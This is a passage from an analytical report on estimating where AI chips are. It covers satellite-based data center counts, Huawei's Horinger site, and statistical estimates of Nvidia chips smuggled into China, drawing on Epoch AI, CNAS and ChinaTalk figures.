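Site counts lag deliveries because they change only when a building or cluster starts running. The record for Colossus 2 stays at 278,000 H100e from October 2025 until April 2026, then doubles to 556,000 in one step. The 110,000 B300s that account for the increase must have arrived earlier, some perhaps months earlier. Epoch AI corrected for this lag in one case by counting some B200s that had been delivered in fall 2025 but were not yet running.

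A site's estimated chip count can fall even when no chips have left. The estimate for Colossus 1 dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, while xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers, and recovered in November. An investigator who mistook the drop for a shipment would have searched elsewhere for 67,000 H100e that were probably still in the building.

### Huawei's Horinger site

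Huawei's sales data are too poor to show where its chips went, so site evidence is more valuable in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of almost identical buildings. They left out the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

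Satellite images show possible signs of activity. One shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored smears on some fans suggest that the fans were turning when the satellite passed. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

A building with full cooling may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger area. This leaves 170 MW for the three running buildings, though AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than the area's average.

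Cottier and Bye then assumed each building's chips were the models Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power when they published. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the share to 5.5%.

The images are good evidence that Huawei runs a large data center there, but weak evidence of how many Ascends it has sold. The chip mix comes from the sales estimates, and the site would hold only about 11% of the 910Cs in those estimates, so Huawei could have sold far fewer and still filled it.

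### The share of computing power at known sites

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that entered service from 2019 to early 2025. They relied mainly on company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers, and records of the systems used to train notable AI models. They estimated that their dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

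Coverage depended heavily on whether companies had a reason to publicize the systems. The dataset included 20–37% of H100s and H200s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and no H20s. It covered 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's and 10% of Amazon's. Nvidia and AMD like to advertise their customers' systems, while Google has little reason to describe its own beyond a few large ones. Chinese owners may keep quiet to avoid US scrutiny.

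Satellite images reduce the dependence on announcements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 US sites in November 2025, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46% across 99 sites, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The share rose only two percentage points because the world total had grown too.

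A rough calculation supports the estimate that the 99 sites hold 46% of the world's running capacity. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100e per MW, and at that ratio the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites would support 17 million H100e. If that is 46% of the total, the total is about 37 million. Extrapolating from past sales gives nearly 40 million H100e sold by the end of September, some of which would not have been running yet. The 17 million is probably a little high because older sites have less efficient chips.

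Known sites probably hold a smaller share of the world's chips than of its computing power. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024, so the sites it lists have more of the newest and fastest chips. Many A100s are probably in buildings it never looked for.

### Where chips escape the search

Even a fairly large cluster can go unnoticed. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A single site with 90 MW of IT power could run 43,000 B200s, equivalent to about 108,000 H100s, which is more than Horinger has.

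Purchases are even harder to match to rented rooms in shared buildings, because the cooling units on the roof serve every tenant and the permit may name only the landlord. A neocloud could run 480 B200s in a room with 1 MW of IT power, and an analyst could not distinguish them in the images from a bank's ordinary servers next door.

Universities and offices may need only a few machines. An eight-GPU H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, too little to require a new substation or a row of generators. Universities sometimes announce their larger systems or submit them to the Top500, which helps in compiling a list like the one by Pilz and colleagues, but China stopped submitting systems in 2022.

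The cooling model also fails for some large data centers. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate such sites from other evidence.

Chips in storage use no power and need no cooling, so a satellite image would show only a warehouse, even for a stockpile as large as the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips would equal about 600,000 H100e, more than seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger.

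## Estimating the chips that the records miss

For some chips, accurate records end with the first sale. The best-studied examples are the restricted Nvidia chips that smugglers have moved into mainland China. Nvidia booked these sales, so the chips are already in the world total, and an estimate of smuggling only reassigns them from other countries and owners to China. Most are probably among the 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips with no named owner, since Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

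In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. Epoch's model estimates the total once from diversion cases outside China and once from the resale market inside it. Nearly every smuggled chip should go through both diversion and resale, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

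### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It left out attempts known to have failed. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000, so these two cases make up 89% of the total. The other ten range from six A100s to about 10,000 chips.

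Some allegations may be false, and some smuggling never comes to light. The basic calculation corrects for both:

**smuggled total = alleged total × share that is true ÷ share detected**

Epoch AI's middle values are 80% for the share that is true and 25% for the share detected. This gives

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 900,000 H100e,

which is 70% more than the published median of 530,000. Most of the difference comes from separate discounts for the two largest cases, which appear only in a note. For Supermicro, the model assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips. At the middle of these ranges:

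| | Alleged H100e | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten other cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Using 191,000 in the formula gives about 610,000, which leaves a difference of 80,000 that the notes don't explain. That difference would disappear if the model's typical draw had about 14,000 of Megaspeed's chips going to China instead of 25,000, but the note gives only the ends of the range.

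### What share of smuggling comes to light

The detection rate matters more than anything else on this side of the model:

| Detection rate | Without the case discounts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. The note's version fits the results better. The published low end is 180,000, but a detection rate of 80% would by itself lower the median of 530,000 to about 166,000, and the model's other uncertainties should push the low end down further.

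The middle value of 25% is based on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. Epoch AI considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because they too involve financial deception. It also argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals.

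That argument is reasonable, but export controls are harder to enforce than tax or accounting rules. A tax office receives returns from most of the people it polices, and listed companies have auditors. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to CNAS, and Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. This suggests a rate below 25%.

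Chip smuggling may also be concentrated in a few very large operations, which would make the share of smuggled chips found higher than the share of schemes found. Suppose four large schemes smuggle 50,000 chips each and 100 small ones smuggle 1,000 each, for 300,000 chips in all. If investigators find two of the large schemes and ten of the small ones, they have found about 12% of the schemes but 37% of the chips. Dividing the 110,000 chips found by the share of schemes found would give an estimate of about 950,000, more than three times the true number.

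A fixed detection rate is also a problem when a new case appears. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports an allegation from two unnamed people that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. It isn't clear how many of these chips are already counted in the Megaspeed case. If none are, and they are as fast as H100s on average, the alleged total rises from 282,000 to 522,000 H100e. With the detection rate still at 25%, the estimate without discounts would then rise from 900,000 to 1.7 million.

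But the number of chips in China didn't change when the new case was reported. If the true total is 660,000 and 80% of the allegations are true, investigators and journalists have now found 63% of the smuggled computing power, counting the new case. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether to raise the estimate of the total or of the detection rate.

### Counting resellers in China

Selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, so resellers advertise and reporters can talk to them. Gamers Nexus met middlemen, users and repair shops for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on more than 70 distributors, 25 of which it had contacted. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11.

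CNAS used this reporting and its own searches to estimate that there were 38 to 150 resellers in 2024, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range, on a scale where equal steps multiply rather than add, is about 75 resellers and 1,565 chips a year:

75 × 1,565 = about 117,000 chips.

The weak point is the number of chips per reseller. News reports collected by CNAS suggest an average of only about 200 a year, which would make the total 15,000. CNAS chose a much wider range because some reports described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because larger sellers may have gone unnoticed. It also warns that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the number of large sellers, which nobody has counted.

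Epoch AI uses the same ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widens the number of resellers to 20–200, because fewer reports gave a count that year. It also allows for larger sellers in the months after the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Smugglers then brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China within three months, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. One seller reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

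Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with a reseller. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of smuggled chips go through resellers, with an interval of 57–96%, and scales up its resale-based estimate to include the rest. At 82%, this adds 22%. The scaled estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Online listings offer a rough check on the size of this market. Of the 132 listings that CNAS found, 57 were for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers on one of the three sites stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives

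57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs.

CNAS considers these data unreliable, and some listings are probably fake. But buyers of thousands of chips probably negotiate privately, so the listings may miss their purchases. The figure is for stock on offer in December 2024, not for a year's sales.

### Combining the two results

| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
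| Resale | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities, yet the combined median is closer to the resale estimate. This is because each run of the simulation takes a weighted average of one draw from each estimate. Both estimates have a small chance of very high values, and a single high draw pulls up the average, which raises the median.

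Averaging also narrows the interval, because an unusually low draw on one side is rarely paired with an equally low one on the other. The two sides are closer to competing guesses about one number than to separate measurements with unrelated errors, so this narrowing is hard to justify. If each run instead picked one side at random, the median would be between 530,000 and 700,000 and the interval would be roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

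The difference affects the low end of the estimate. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but the published intervals imply that each side, taken alone, leaves a roughly 10–20% chance that it is lower.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024. In October 2023 the same researchers had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. By June 2025 their median estimate for that year was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In addition to resellers, CNAS allows a 20% chance that one to ten cloud companies acted as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending on 40% to 99% of them. It also allows a 5% chance that the whole approach is wrong.

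ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from the CNAS median and adds its own simulation for 2025, which gives 312,000 H100e. The total is 452,000. Epoch AI compares the three, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
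| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power because they assume different mixes of chip models. For 2024, A100s make up about a third of CNAS's chips and about a sixth of Epoch AI's. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half are Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. ChinaTalk also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. If it used the table's 2024 figure of 103,000 H100e instead, its total would be 415,000.

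The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, and the resale side of Epoch AI's estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of resellers and sales per reseller. If CNAS's range for sales per reseller is ten times too high, all three estimates are too high. The Supermicro case is another shared input. News of it raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

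A better check would start from a separate measurement of China's total AI computing power and subtract the lawful part. In a comment under ChinaTalk's article, a reader cites a Chinese government speech that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit rate, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of 460,000 for lawful imports and 904,000 for Chinese-made chips leaves about 240,000.

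That is lower than all the medians for the two years, but the method isn't precise enough to refute them. ChinaTalk's interval for Chinese-made chips runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million, which alone would put the remainder anywhere from 590,000 down to 50,000. It's also unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips.

### Why capture-recapture doesn't work here

Biologists have a standard way to estimate a population they can't count. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch shows roughly what share of the population they caught the first time. With *n₁* items on the first list, *n₂* on the second and *m* on both, the estimate is

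**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose investigators collect 200 GPU serial numbers from repair shops and 150 from resale listings, and ten numbers appear on both lists. One in 15 of the listed GPUs had been through a repair shop, so the 200 repaired ones are probably about one in 15 of all the GPUs:

200 × 150 ÷ 10 = 3,000.

Diversion cases and resale reports look like two such lists, but nobody knows which chips are on both. Epoch AI can't tell how many of the roughly 24,000 chips in the *Financial Times* report were also among the roughly 80,000 in the Supermicro case. The answer depends entirely on that overlap:

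| Chips on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 24,000 | 80,000 |
| 12,000 | 160,000 |
| 2,400 | 800,000 |

Five cases, covering about 9,300 chips, appear on both of Epoch AI's lists. They don't help with the estimate, because each comes from reporting that covered both the diversion and the resale. The formula requires a second search that finds some of the same chips by chance.

Even with serial numbers, the two lists would have to be independent. Prosecutors and reporters both tend to find large sellers, so the same chips are likely to appear on both lists, which makes *m* too high and the estimate too low. Chips that a company imports for itself and repairs in-house might never appear on either list. A government with server makers' build records and serial numbers from seizures could still try the method and treat the result as a likely minimum.

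### Are the totals too high or too low?

Nvidia says smuggling is minor. In May 2025, Jensen Huang argued that the hardware is too large to smuggle easily (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). By October 2026, the company was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

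The argument that servers are too large to smuggle is hard to maintain after Malaysian customs found 102 of them in two air shipments. The claim that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" is more defensible when compared with Nvidia's total sales. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e, about 5% of the computing power of all the Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025. But that would be a third of China's stock, and this share matters more for export controls.

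There are better reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. CNAS says its model concentrates on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably understates the difficulties. Megaspeed's chips may also not be missing. According to Grunewald, Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, though it hasn't said how many were there. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited reportedly denied having Megaspeed's servers. Removing Megaspeed would lower the diversion calculation from about 610,000 to 430,000 H100e.

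The discount on the Supermicro figure, however, could be smaller. Grunewald points out that the servers reportedly sent to one company in Bangkok would need more than 100 MW of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW. This makes it less likely that half of them stayed there.

Others suspect a much larger trade. C4ADS considers its count of shipments an understatement, but the count is so small that it is consistent with any of the estimates. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* lists an estimate by the investment bank D.A. Davidson that at least 25% of Nvidia's chips ultimately serve Chinese demand. This estimate, like Culper's own, covers more than smuggled chips. A quarter of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would be 3.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk's medians for lawful imports, chips rented abroad and smuggling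 add up to 1.9 million, and smuggling makes up less than a quarter of that total.

Evidence from outside the indictments and the resale market would help most. One example is the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures, although some of those servers may also appear in the Supermicro case. Another is from October 2026, when the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network, according to Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. That is only about four servers, and Lava couldn't determine where they were. But repeated searches could produce a list of chips that doesn't depend on resellers talking to reporters.
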